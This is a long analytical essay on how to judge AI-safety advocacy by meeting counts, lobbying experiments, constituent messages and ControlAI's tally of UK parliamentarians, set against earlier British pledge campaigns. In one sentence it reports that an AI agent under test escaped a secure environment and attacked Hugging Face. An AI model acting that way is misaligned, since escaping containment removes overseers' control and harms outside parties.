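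The Center for AI Policy did not publish how many different offices its 406 meetings covered. Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote that its staff met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. From its launch in June 2023 to May 2025, the group averaged about 53 meetings a quarter, or one for every ten of the 535 offices in Congress. It was short-staffed for much of that time, so its pace was probably higher by the end, but it must have met only a fairly small set of people regularly. That may well be the right strategy, because a few dozen staffers on the relevant committees have more influence over an AI bill than several hundred elsewhere.

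An outsider cannot check such totals against official records. US lobbyists have to file reports, but the reports don't list individual meetings. Congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* (2026) reproduces one that covers AI policy, deepfakes and cybersecurity. It names four lobbyists and a fee of $50,000, but it lists only the House of Representatives and the Senate as the bodies contacted and doesn't show how many meetings took place. British MPs don't have to disclose their meetings.

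### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy said in its founding announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, that it would turn ideas into legislative text and try to get meaningful legislation passed while interest lasted, while building a coalition for later. The group began with four volunteers, never had more than ten full-time employees, and by 2025 had two lobbyists covering all of Congress.

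In May 2025, Green-Lowe announced that the group would have to close within about 30 days unless it raised more money. It had about $150,000 left and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Besides the 406 meetings, it had held 20 events and published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers. Green-Lowe distinguished these outputs from outcomes. In three cases, congressional offices had accepted the group's edits to their bills, for example to give a safety office more power or protect its officials' financial independence. Three offices had quoted the group in press releases about bills it supported. Other offices had invited it to propose additions to the annual defence and spending bills, and it had sent 15 proposals.

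None of the edited bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is reasonable because very few bills of any kind became law that session. But a group can nearly always give this explanation, so the outcome of those bills is poor evidence either way.

The group's reputation with donors changed far more than its activity did. In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. In 2025, Green-Lowe listed eight funders and individual donors who had turned the group down, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. None gave specific criticisms that they could share. Some said they had found more promising opportunities, some that they no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some that third parties had advised against funding the group. One major donor said they estimate how much good a law would do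 if it passed, then ask how close it came to passing. By that standard, meetings matter only if they bring the law closer to passing. The group had no powerful sponsor in Congress for its own draft bill.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many effective altruist donors discuss grants, one reader objected that the group's accomplishments were hard to verify, having searched for public writing by its staff and found little. The director disputed this, saying that the group sent a weekly newsletter and an annual report with links to press coverage, and that anyone could attend its public events and see which congressional staff came. The group had also sent the reader a 15-page document estimating how much it had reduced the risk of catastrophe. The director added that the group would gladly have taken donors to a meeting if they had raised the concern earlier.

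This answers the charge that the group might have exaggerated its activity, which few people seem to have believed anyway, but it is weaker evidence that the activity mattered. A donor who sat in on a meeting could confirm that it happened and that the staffer was friendly, but not whether the office would later back a bill. The accepted edits were better evidence, but Green-Lowe would not name the offices, because naming them would seriously breach Washington's norms. Some of the group's strongest evidence therefore had to stay confidential, though donors could perhaps have solved this by asking a few staffers, in confidence, how they used the group's advice.

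Green-Lowe was aware that meetings alone prove little, since even an unwelcome group can usually get one or two with a junior staffer, because humouring it is easier than refusing. Green-Lowe argued that the Center for AI Policy had gone well beyond this, since legislative directors and committee lawyers met its staff repeatedly and often contacted the group first. If so, a count of how often offices asked the group for advice would have been more informative than its total of 406 meetings, and harder to inflate by sending more emails, but the group did not publish one.

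Outsiders disagreed about why it had funding problems. A government relations professional who had met Green-Lowe said that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders had made donating riskier for well-known people. Another commenter noted that many large funders own shares in AI companies or are close to people who do, and might avoid groups that could slow AI down, but was not confident that this explained the decision not to fund the group. Others reasoned that if every major funder had declined, the funders probably knew something unfavourable that they could not publish. A collaborator, however, called the team competent and well connected, and at least one individual donor gave $10,000.

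After the group closed in 2025, a former employee published a mixed account of its work. It said the group had hired too quickly and put some people in unsuitable jobs, and that disagreements about strategy had contributed to two founding members leaving. The former employee also thought funders held advocacy to a very high standard and favoured research because they knew it better. The account said the staff didn't really know what impact the group had had. The former employee thought its main value lay in relationships that would be useful in a future crisis, but the group closed before anyone could find out whether they would be.

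The dispute therefore doesn't show that the meetings were worthless. Both sides accepted that several hundred had taken place, but a group gaining influence was about as likely to reach that total as one that offices were humouring. The total's likelihood ratio, as defined in the previous section, was close to 1 for the question the donors cared about. No one had a record of how many meetings similar groups had held before succeeding or failing, so donors had nothing to compare 406 with.

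When the Center for AI Policy asked for money for its 2025 budget, it called its draft legislation its biggest accomplishment so far and did not mention how many meetings it had held. It rated political gridlock as a small risk.

### Experiments on access and persuasion

A few political scientists have worked with campaigns to test what gets a lawmaker's attention and what happens afterwards. They assigned lawmakers to treatments at random, so any systematic difference between the groups came from the treatment rather than the lawmakers' existing views.

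Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether congressional offices give donors more access. A political organisation asked 191 offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. All of these people had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only to a random subset of offices. When it described the visitors simply as constituents, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% when it described them as donors. If meetings with somewhat less senior policy staff are included, visitors described as donors got access between three and four times as often.

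The result supports Green-Lowe's view that a meeting with a senior person means more than one with a junior staffer, because offices ration senior people's time. It also shows that an office may grant a meeting because of who the visitors are rather than what they want. A campaign that recruits wealthy supporters could therefore get more senior meetings without becoming more likely to succeed. Kalla and Broockman did not study what members did after the meetings, so their experiment does not show whether access leads to votes.

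An attendee's seniority also means different things in different legislatures. In ControlAI's first UK briefings, the parliamentarian attended nine times out of ten, partly because British parliamentarians have few staff to send. A briefing with a backbench MP is therefore less of an achievement than one with a member of Congress. The figure of 279 appears to add the two together, which hides this difference.

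The setting of a meeting may also matter. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned legislators in a US state legislature to meet a professional lobbyist in their offices, to meet the lobbyist in a social setting such as a restaurant, or to receive no lobbying. Those approached socially were more likely to support the policy publicly. Public support is closer to enactment than a meeting is, but it is not a vote. If the finding holds more widely, a group that meets legislators only in their offices may gain less from each meeting than opponents who meet them socially.

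AI companies have put considerable effort into social contact. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) used travel disclosures to trace a series of tours for senior congressional aides. A non-profit whose advisers come mainly from industry paid for the aides to visit companies such as Meta, Amazon and Palantir, in cities including San Francisco and London. A lobbyist might record such a trip as a single contact. The Center for AI Policy, on a much smaller budget, ran happy hours for staffers, partly to reach people who would not have agreed to a meeting.

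In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe an experiment that dealt directly with AI policy. They worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story about AI and others gave expert information. The researchers measured engagement, such as whether legislators clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, even on a technical subject. This can help advocates write invitations, but clicking a link takes little effort and doesn't commit a legislator to anything.

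None of these three experiments followed a policy through to enactment. That would be difficult because a legislature passes or rejects a bill as a whole. Researchers can compare 100 legislators with another 100, but they would need many bills to test an effect on enactment. A campaign could still test its effect on individual lawmakers. ControlAI began by contacting every UK lawmaker, and a group planning to do the same could choose at random whom to approach first. It could then check whether those lawmakers spoke or voted differently in the months before it reached the others.

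### Whom industry meets

UK ministers have to publish their meetings with outside organisations. lgonza and a co-author found at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry or other pro-AI groups, and about one with ControlAI, in these disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the industry meetings, or about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times, compared with 28 times for all non-industry groups combined.

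The comparison matters because ministers largely decide which bills get parliamentary time, but lgonza and the co-author say it is not like for like. Their figures compare industry's ministerial meetings with those of a group that mostly seeks out backbenchers. The disclosures leave out companies' meetings with ordinary MPs, which may also be numerous. Several parliamentarians, especially MPs and their staff, told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. The disclosures also omit informal contacts and meetings with special advisers, so they might not include ControlAI's briefing for the prime minister's office. Ministers meet companies for many reasons, including investment and public services, so a meeting about building a data centre, for example, is not necessarily lobbying against regulation.

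Even so, ministerial meetings have two advantages as an indicator. The government publishes the list, so a campaign can't change what counts as a meeting, and ministers have real power over legislation. If safety groups' share of these meetings rose from almost nothing to a quarter, that would probably be a better sign that a British law will pass than another 100 briefings for backbenchers. No one has yet tested this against bills that passed or failed.

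Meeting counts can make groups that want to stop legislation look more successful than they are. In 2024, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists said the industry's many briefings had worked, citing the lack of movement on bills to regulate AI. By then the number of organisations lobbying on AI had almost tripled in a year, to 460. They may be right, but most bills in Congress fail without anyone lobbying against them. The same caution applies outside AI. Montoya reported that the American Civil Liberties Union had held 41 congressional briefings and 206 constituent meetings in a year and had helped to stop five of the six anti-immigrant measures it opposed (83%). Some of those five would probably have failed anyway.

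### Messages from constituents

ControlAI's website helps people write to their lawmakers. By January 2026, according to Andrea, more than 30,000 people had used it to send over 160,000 messages, or about five each, to lawmakers in the US and UK about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI later reported a total of more than 195,000 messages. An American who writes twice to their representative and both senators sends six messages, so the number of people is a better measure of public support than the number of messages.

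Both numbers look small next to what Congress receives. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Congress gets more than 81 million communications a year, from policy demands to requests for tours, or about 150,000 per member. If all of ControlAI's 160,000 messages had gone to Congress within one year, they would have made up about 0.2% of that total, roughly what one member receives. Neblo (2025) estimated in testimony to the same committee that about one in seven American adults, or more than 35 million people, contacts their member of Congress each year. In a survey, 22% said they had done so, but people tend to exaggerate their civic activity. Neblo added that the volume regularly overwhelms staff.

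Large advocacy groups can also send far more messages. According to Montoya, the American Civil Liberties Union's supporters took over three million online actions and made 56,000 phone calls in the same year as its 206 constituent meetings. For a small organisation, 30,000 participants is still a considerable achievement, and an office may notice even a few messages on an unfamiliar subject. But the total alone doesn't show how many offices received enough messages to notice.

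The content of constituents' messages probably matters more than their number. ModernAction, whose site helps people contact Congress, states that 92% of congressional staff say individual messages influence undecided lawmakers, compared with 56% for form letters. It doesn't name the survey and has an interest in encouraging messages, and staff may be poor judges of what changes a lawmaker's mind. Still, it is plausible that individual messages have more influence, because a personal letter takes time and people who don't care much about an issue seldom write one. Online tools reduce the time and effort needed, which increases the number of messages but makes each one weaker evidence that the sender cares.

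Experiments provide some evidence that messages can change legislators' votes. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) studied a campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. Supporters emailed a random selection of state legislators, and a comparison of their votes on the bill with those of the other legislators showed that the emails had a substantial effect. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested phone calls to Michigan legislators and found that contact raised the probability of supporting a bill by about 12 percentage points.

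These experiments are the most relevant for predicting policy because they measured votes, but neither result transfers easily to superintelligence. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, who each represent a few thousand people, earn $100 a year and have no personal staff to filter their email. They receive far fewer messages than members of Congress do. The emails also made a specific request about an imminent vote on a familiar subject. ControlAI's messages have mostly gone to legislatures where no vote on superintelligence was due, so any effect would have to last until there was one.

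lgonza and the co-author roughly estimate that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led about five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. They do not explain how they separated the effect of the emails from other influences, and some of these lawmakers might have signed anyway. But the estimate also leaves out signatures the emails may have gained indirectly by making MPs more willing to accept a briefing, as García Martínez believes they did.

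About a quarter of ControlAI's mailing list is in the UK, but British emails make up only about 6% of the 160,000 messages. Most of the rest presumably went to American lawmakers, and ControlAI has not published a similar estimate for them. It could produce one with Bergan's method by picking half of the congressional districts at random before its next appeal, asking only subscribers there to write, and then comparing how many members from each half took up the issue.

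## ControlAI's tally of UK parliamentarians

ControlAI's supporter tally is better evidence of political backing than its count of meetings, because signing its statement means taking a public position. ControlAI also publishes the names, so outsiders can check what the signatories did afterward.

### How the count grew

lgonza and the co-author date ControlAI's first emails to parliamentarians to December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. ControlAI's page on its UK work gives November 2024, and García Martínez dated the first UK meetings to that September. The tally passed 100 in December 2025, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported. Andrea put it at over 110 in a report on the period to January 2026, and it stood at 125 on 5 May. At the end of July Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national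 and global security threat?*, wrote of more than 125. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, its home page, gave the same figure in August, which is the latest available.

ControlAI therefore gained eight or nine supporters a month in its first year and about five a month from then until May. Growth may have slowed further over the summer, but "more than 125" is too vague to confirm it. Staff may also have turned to preparing the September bill.

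Of the 125 parliamentarians, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In May, ControlAI's supporters' page, *Campaign Statement*, had 121 entries, including one duplicate, so it listed 120 people. All 32 devolved members were on the page, so the five missing names must all belong to Westminster.

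| Legislature | Named supporters | Seats | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 6.8% |
| House of Lords | 44 | About 800 (no fixed size) | 5–6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Senedd (Wales) | 9 | 60 before the May 2026 election | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |
| Total | 120 | About 1,730 | 7% |

lgonza and the co-author give a higher share, 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That implies about 1,400 parliamentarians, which is close to the size of the Commons and Lords combined. They seem to have included devolved members among the supporters but left them out of the total. The difference is small, but the devolved members also make up a quarter of the tally and have no vote on a law for the whole UK. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, two days after the count of 125, so some of those 25 supporters have probably left office.

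The party mix is more useful for forecasting. Of the 44 named MPs, 25 won their seats for Labour in 2024, or about 6% of the Labour MPs elected that year. Several of them, including John McDonnell, have since temporarily lost the party whip after voting against the government. Three of the 44 are Conservatives, one is a Liberal Democrat, and 13 come from the Scottish National Party, Plaid Cymru and the Greens, which together won only 17 of the 650 seats. All four Plaid Cymru MPs signed, as did all four Greens elected in 2024. Support is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but thinnest in the parties that have formed or might lead a government. Ministers have to defend government policy, so they can rarely sign such a statement even if they agree with it.

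### What the signatories agreed to

The statement's signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They contrast specialised AI, which helps science and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". They say the UK can gain AI's benefits and limit its risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

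A lawmaker can sign this text without supporting a ban. A licensing scheme or compulsory safety tests would count as binding regulation, and a lawmaker could favour either while wanting British companies to build ever more capable AI. The promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to keep it. An opposition MP can sign to draw attention to ministers' failure to do so.

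Signing doesn't commit anyone to a view on extinction either, because that paragraph only reports what other people have said. This distinction is easy to miss. The report in California Insider originally named the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as backers of ControlAI's campaign. According to a correction, they had signed an earlier statement by a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, and ControlAI's page mentions that statement.

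ControlAI describes the tally in several ways. Andrea calls it a coalition of lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, which fits the text well. ControlAI's home page goes further, presenting the 125 as supporters of a campaign on preventing extinction, below a headline that calls for prohibiting superintelligence. In Andrea's account of how the campaign should succeed, awareness among lawmakers produces a coalition that makes a ban possible. The tally may well measure progress towards that coalition, but a reader who saw only the home page would probably think 125 lawmakers had asked for a ban.

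Alex Sobel, who later introduced ControlAI's bill, has used the list to argue for two different policies. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he cited more than 100 supporters to argue for an AI bill that would leave specialised AI free to develop, with the AI Security Institute, a government body, as the likely regulator. Seven months later, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he cited the coalition of more than 125 while announcing a bill to prohibit superintelligence, although the supporters had not signed anything new in between.

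Other signatories may want something milder. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who speaks for the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails. She did not mention a ban, though this was a single interview and she may support one. The aims she listed are closer to the statement than to ControlAI's headline.

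How much a signature reveals about a politician's views depends partly on how much effort or risk signing involves. Voting against one's own party can end a career, so someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to do it. To join ControlAI's list, an MP or peer only has to email the organisation and agree to have their name and face on its website. The first few supporters took some risk, because extinction from AI sounded eccentric to many politicians in early 2025 and few others had signed. The hundredth supporter joined a list that already included former ministers and two bishops. We can reasonably infer that a signatory was willing to be publicly associated with concern about superintelligence and wanted some binding rules. We would need other evidence to know whether they would vote for a ban or spend any time on the subject.

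### How many of those briefed signed

About one in three of the lawmakers in ControlAI's early briefings signed, according to García Martínez. Andrea later gave a rate of about one in two, and lgonza and the co-author give 48.5%. The later figure excludes politicians who already supported the cause before their meeting and those who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the briefing started, which makes it a fairer measure of what a briefing achieves.

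Dividing the 125 signatures by ControlAI's roughly 160 meetings gives a much higher rate, 78%. But the signatures include everyone who signed without a briefing, and the meetings include follow-ups and meetings with staff alone, which would not normally add a new supporter.

Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings of uncommitted lawmakers, a conversion rate of 48.5% would have produced only about 78 of the 125 signatures. At least 47 supporters, or more than a third, must have signed some other way, unless ControlAI often briefed several lawmakers at once. The devolved figures support this. ControlAI had held only about 31 briefings with devolved members or their staff by February 2026, yet by May it had 32 devolved supporters. lgonza and the co-author write that the 125 signatories came from the meetings, which is hard to reconcile with their own conversion rate. They attribute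 only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Others may have signed because a colleague asked, or because ControlAI's own email persuaded them.

A supporter who signed by email may already have been convinced, or may have considered it only briefly. ControlAI could help by publishing how many signed by each route.

The rise from a third to a half also has several possible causes. García Martínez's team may have become better at explaining the subject. Colleagues' recommendations probably brought in more sympathetic people as the list grew. Some of those who had not signed by early 2025 may have taken a few months to decide, which would raise the rate without any change in the briefings. An analyst could rule out this last explanation by counting how many of the lawmakers briefed each month signed within 90 days.

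The rate, even if calculated correctly, covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet. Andrea says that ControlAI began by contacting every UK lawmaker. If so, about 7% of those it contacted have signed. A donor who expects half of the next 100 lawmakers to sign would have to assume that they will all accept a meeting.

### What the signatories did next

The last steps of ControlAI's funnel are harder than signing, so they can show whether the signatures reflect real support. lgonza and the co-author count 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence that followed ControlAI's briefings. Even if each statement came from a different lawmaker, that would be about one lawmaker for every six signatories.

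The May 2026 list makes it possible to match some names.

| Act | Lawmakers involved | Found on the May 2026 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening two House of Lords debates, January 2026 | Lord Fairfax, Lord Hunt | Both |
| Amendment on emergency shutdown powers, March 2026 | Sobel and other MPs; 11 co-sponsors reported | Sobel, McDonnell, Sir Desmond Swayne and at least one Plaid Cymru MP |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Sobel and any supporting MPs | Sobel |
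| Letter backing the bill, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | Four of the five people named in press reports |
| Leading a debate in the Commons chamber, November 2026 | Ben Lake | Lake |

Signatories led all of these acts. Lord Fairfax opened the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), and Lord Hunt asked the government about an international moratorium three weeks later. The November debate was the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Leading a debate takes preparation and a public speech, so these acts are stronger signals than a name on a website, but they come from only four of the tally's 93 Westminster members.

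The amendment had 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, according to lgonza and the co-author, who name McDonnell and Swayne as signatories of the statement. Since all four Plaid Cymru MPs were on the list by May, any co-sponsor from that party was a supporter too. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the backers only as more than ten MPs from several parties. If all 11 were on the list, they would make up about a quarter of the MPs in the tally. Some of the MPs who did not co-sponsor the amendment may not have known about it.

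The bill's sponsors are a weaker test of the tally. UK Parliament (2026) lists Sobel's motion on artificial superintelligence for 8 September, and ControlAI had said in advance that supporters of its campaign would introduce the bill. An MP who introduces a bill this way can name at most 11 colleagues as sponsors, so even a full list would be little evidence about the others in the tally.

The September letter is far more useful because a large group of lawmakers were asked about a ban. Its signatories backed Sobel's bill and urged the prime minister to seek an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Stan names five signatories. Four of them were on the May list (McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service), and the fifth, the broadcaster Baroness Benjamin, was not.

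At most, about three quarters of the tally's Westminster members endorsed a ban within three days of the bill's introduction. That figure assumes that all the letter's signatories were on the tally, and Benjamin's name suggests that the true share is lower. If four in five signatories were existing supporters, as among the five named, the share would be about 60%. But five names are too few for a precise estimate, and journalists chose them because they were well known. With a standard confidence interval, the number of signatories on the tally could be anywhere from about 20 to 70. Comparing the two complete lists would give the actual share.

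Even at the upper limit, about 20 Westminster supporters did not sign the letter. Some may oppose a ban, and others may have missed the email. Those who signed may have changed their minds since joining the tally. In July, according to Ahmed, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped a secure environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A lawmaker who wanted only regulation in 2025 might have wanted a ban after that. The letter is therefore better evidence about support for a ban in September 2026 than about what supporters meant by joining the tally a year earlier.

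It was also somewhat politically riskier than joining the list, at least for Labour members, who were publicly urging their own prime minister to back a bill that the government soon said it did not support. But it did not require anyone to vote against the party.

The overlap may also reflect whom ControlAI asked. ControlAI advised on the amendment, drafted the bill and published the letter, and Lord Hunt thanks it for its support in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). ControlAI presumably asked its existing supporters first each time, so signatories would dominate the results even if plenty of other lawmakers agreed but were never asked. A better test would use something ControlAI did not organise, such as a vote on another group's AI amendment. If signatories defied their party in such a vote more often than similar colleagues who had not signed, that would be good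 evidence that the list identifies committed supporters.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

In the main attempt to judge whether 125 is a large number, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three of the eight sought laws or a referendum: Zero Hour wants a climate and nature bill, the People's Pledge wanted a vote on membership of the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate law. The others were the Conservative Environment Network, the Net Zero Scrutiny Group of Conservative MPs, the international development charity Results UK, a pledge for local councillors on Palestinian rights, and Greenpeace's drive to recruit "climate voters". For each campaign, they report how many people it recruited, how long that took, the staff involved, and the advantages it had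 at launch.

ControlAI does well on these measures. It recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each of its roughly three UK advisers. It also started without advantages that several of the others had, such as founders with political connections, celebrity backing or a public that already cared. This is the strongest part of the study's case, because persuading politicians to sign a statement about an unfamiliar and alarming subject should be harder than adding names to an established cause.

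The ranking is sensitive to what one counts, though. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs, and the Big Ask gathered 412 MPs' signatures on an early day motion, a motion that MPs sign to record a view and that the Commons almost never debates. ControlAI's total mixes MPs with peers and devolved members. Recalculating from the study's own figures gives a different picture:

| Campaign | Lawmakers per year | MPs per year | Lawmakers per year for each parliamentary staff member |
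| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 94 | About 35 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
| Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

Among MPs alone, ControlAI's pace matches Zero Hour's and is well under half that of the People's Pledge. Its efficiency per staff member falls within Zero Hour's range, which reflects the study's estimate that Zero Hour had one to two parliamentary staff. Leaving out peers understates ControlAI's progress, since they also vote on legislation. But the claim that its method is more efficient than Zero Hour's depends on whether Zero Hour's parliamentary staff was closer to one person or two.

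The rates also cover different periods, with ControlAI's covering its first 16 months, Results UK's 40 years and the Conservative Environment Network's 15 years. Campaigns usually recruit their natural allies first, and ControlAI's pace has already slowed, so comparing every campaign's first 16 months would be fairer. If measured from its first meetings in September 2024, ControlAI's rate falls from 94 a year to about 75.

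Some of the study's ratings are matters of judgement. It rates signing ControlAI's statement as a "high" commitment and joining the People's Pledge as a "moderate" one. That seems doubtful, given that many Conservative MPs wanted a referendum that their own leaders opposed, whereas ControlAI's statement asks ministers to keep a promise. The writers have disclosed ties to ControlAI through Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the writers published their working so that others could criticise it, but it is a reason to give little weight to the ratings that nobody else has checked.

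The choice of campaigns also limits the study. lgonza and the co-author describe all eight as well known and relatively successful. That makes them a demanding standard for comparing speed, which counts in ControlAI's favour. But the sample is useless for estimating how often a long list of supporters leads to a law, because campaigns that gathered 100 names and were then forgotten had little chance of being included.

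The study measures sign-ups rather than laws, and it contains no budgets and no comparison with other ways of reducing the risk of extinction. It therefore can't support its claim that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options. It does support the narrower conclusion that a small team without political contacts can sign up lawmakers unusually quickly.

The study argues that ControlAI must have been the main reason these lawmakers spoke out, because nothing similar had happened in other countries. This is plausible, but we can't test it the usual way, by comparing lawmakers the campaign contacted with those it didn't, because ControlAI approached everyone.

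### The case for the tally

ControlAI's staff want politicians to know that other politicians are worried, and a public list achieves that better than private conversations, even if some signatories do not yet favour a ban. A backbencher who fears looking foolish can see that a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose, and a former defence secretary, Lord Browne, have signed. A mild statement suits this purpose because it brings in people who would have refused a stronger one, and ControlAI can ask them for more later.

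The events of 2026 fit this account. When ControlAI wanted a debate, an amendment or a bill, it had willing lawmakers in both Houses and several parties. A campaign with only five supporters could have found an MP to introduce a bill, but it would have struggled to gather 70 names for a letter within days. Broad support also offers some protection against election losses. According to lgonza and a co-author, the Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, when the Conservatives lost heavily.

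For this purpose, the tally is a useful measure of how many lawmakers ControlAI can ask for support with some hope that they will agree. It becomes less informative as it grows, because each new name does less to reassure the next potential signatory and is more likely to belong to someone with only a mild interest. A forecaster would learn more from the share of supporters who take a second step. By September 2026, 30 more names on the letter (from 70 to 100) would probably have been a better sign for the bill than 30 more on the statement (from 125 to 155).

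### Lists in Canada and Germany

ControlAI's newer statements are more direct. The Canadian one asks the government to negotiate an international ban on developing superintelligence, with verification, so a Canadian signature is much better evidence of support for a ban than a British one. More than 30 lawmakers had signed by August 2026. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* names Conservatives, senators and an independent among them. It also lists Martin Champoux as signing on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the total depends on whether his signature counts as one supporter or a whole parliamentary group.

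ControlAI's one staff member in Canada had met about 100 lawmakers by May, which suggests that around 30% of those met sign, compared with about half in the UK. The stronger request in Canada may have deterred some lawmakers. But the UK rate was also about a third in the campaign's early months, so the difference could disappear with time.

The German list had one name in April 2026, Matthias David Mieves. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany called for protecting Germans from superintelligence but then urged Canada to negotiate the ban, apparently because that line was copied from the Canadian version.

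## What signed pledges led to in earlier campaigns

ControlAI's list is too new to show whether lawmakers' signatures lead to legislation. Older campaigns in Britain and Australia also collected lawmakers' names, and enough time has passed to see what their governments did next.

### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005. The campaign asked MPs to sign an early day motion calling for a law that would require Britain to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3% every year. By November 2006, 412 MPs had signed, 64% of the Commons and a majority of every party. That month the government put a climate bill in its programme for the coming session, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

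This campaign is the best case for signatures as a predictor, but the order of events weakens it. Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* gives enough dates to compare the number of signatures with the government's position. Childs helped run the campaign, which is more of a concern for the paper's view of who deserves credit than for its dates. More than 200 MPs had signed by July 2005 and about 300 by May 2006. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary when the campaign began, rejected the need for a law, and David Miliband, who took over in 2006, didn't support one at first either.

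On 1 September 2006, when there were 380 signatures, the Conservative leader David Cameron appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill. The Liberal Democrats' environment spokesperson backed it the same day. Miliband said privately that Labour could not be seen as the only party against the idea, and he announced legislation within six weeks of Cameron's endorsement.

Cameron's endorsement as leader of the opposition seems to have moved ministers within weeks, after signatures from almost half the Commons had failed to do so in a year. The signatures may have helped persuade Cameron that the idea was safe, but he had been using the environment to change the Conservatives' image since becoming leader in December 2005 and might have backed a bill anyway. A forecaster who watched only the count would have seen steady growth, with no jump when a law became much more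 likely. Some of the last 32 signatures may have come after Miliband's announcement, too late to help a forecaster.

Early day motions are weak evidence of conviction because MPs give up almost nothing by signing one. The campaigners found that about 200 postcards from constituents were usually enough to get an MP's signature, so local groups tried to reach that number in every constituency. Some 130,000 people asked their MP to support the campaign, or about 200 for each of the 646 MPs. The number of signatures therefore partly measured how well Friends of the Earth covered the country. It may still help forecast votes, since MPs who sign under pressure from constituents may vote under the same pressure.

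The Commons passed the Climate Change Bill by 463 votes to three, with the government in favour. Signatories and non-signatories voted the same way, so the final vote can't show whether signatories would have backed the bill if the government had opposed it. The Act also left out the legally binding annual targets that the campaign had asked for. Miliband called such targets "silly".

Before the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth had used the same method, pressing MPs through their constituents, in campaigns for laws on home energy and road traffic. Carter and Childs call those campaigns much less successful. One difference is that the earlier campaigns sought private member's bills, while the Big Ask held out for a government bill.

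### Zero Hour and the Climate and Nature Bill

Zero Hour has campaigned since 2019 for a Climate and Nature Bill, which would write the UK's international commitments on climate and biodiversity into domestic law. According to lgonza and a co-author, the campaign had 246 parliamentary supporters, 192 of them MPs (30% of the Commons) and 54 of them peers. These supporters backed a particular bill, which is a more specific commitment than signing a statement of concern.

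The bill also had a better start than most private member's bills. Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat MP, introduced it through the annual ballot, which gives a few backbenchers time for a debate on a Friday. MPs debated it on 24 January 2025 but never voted on the bill itself. The government moved to adjourn, and the motion passed by 120 votes to seven, according to The Independent's *Climate and nature recovery law blocked from progressing in the Commons*.

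So at most seven of the 192 supporters voted to keep the debate going. Most supporters had little reason to oppose the adjournment, even if they still backed the bill, because Savage had agreed not to push for a vote in exchange for talks with ministers. According to Zero Hour's *CAN Bill*, Labour supporters also faced the threat of a three-line whip, the strictest instruction a party gives its MPs on how to vote. A government has no need to threaten its own MPs over a bill that few of them support, so the threat suggests that much of the support was real, but it also shows how easily ministers could keep that support from affecting the outcome.

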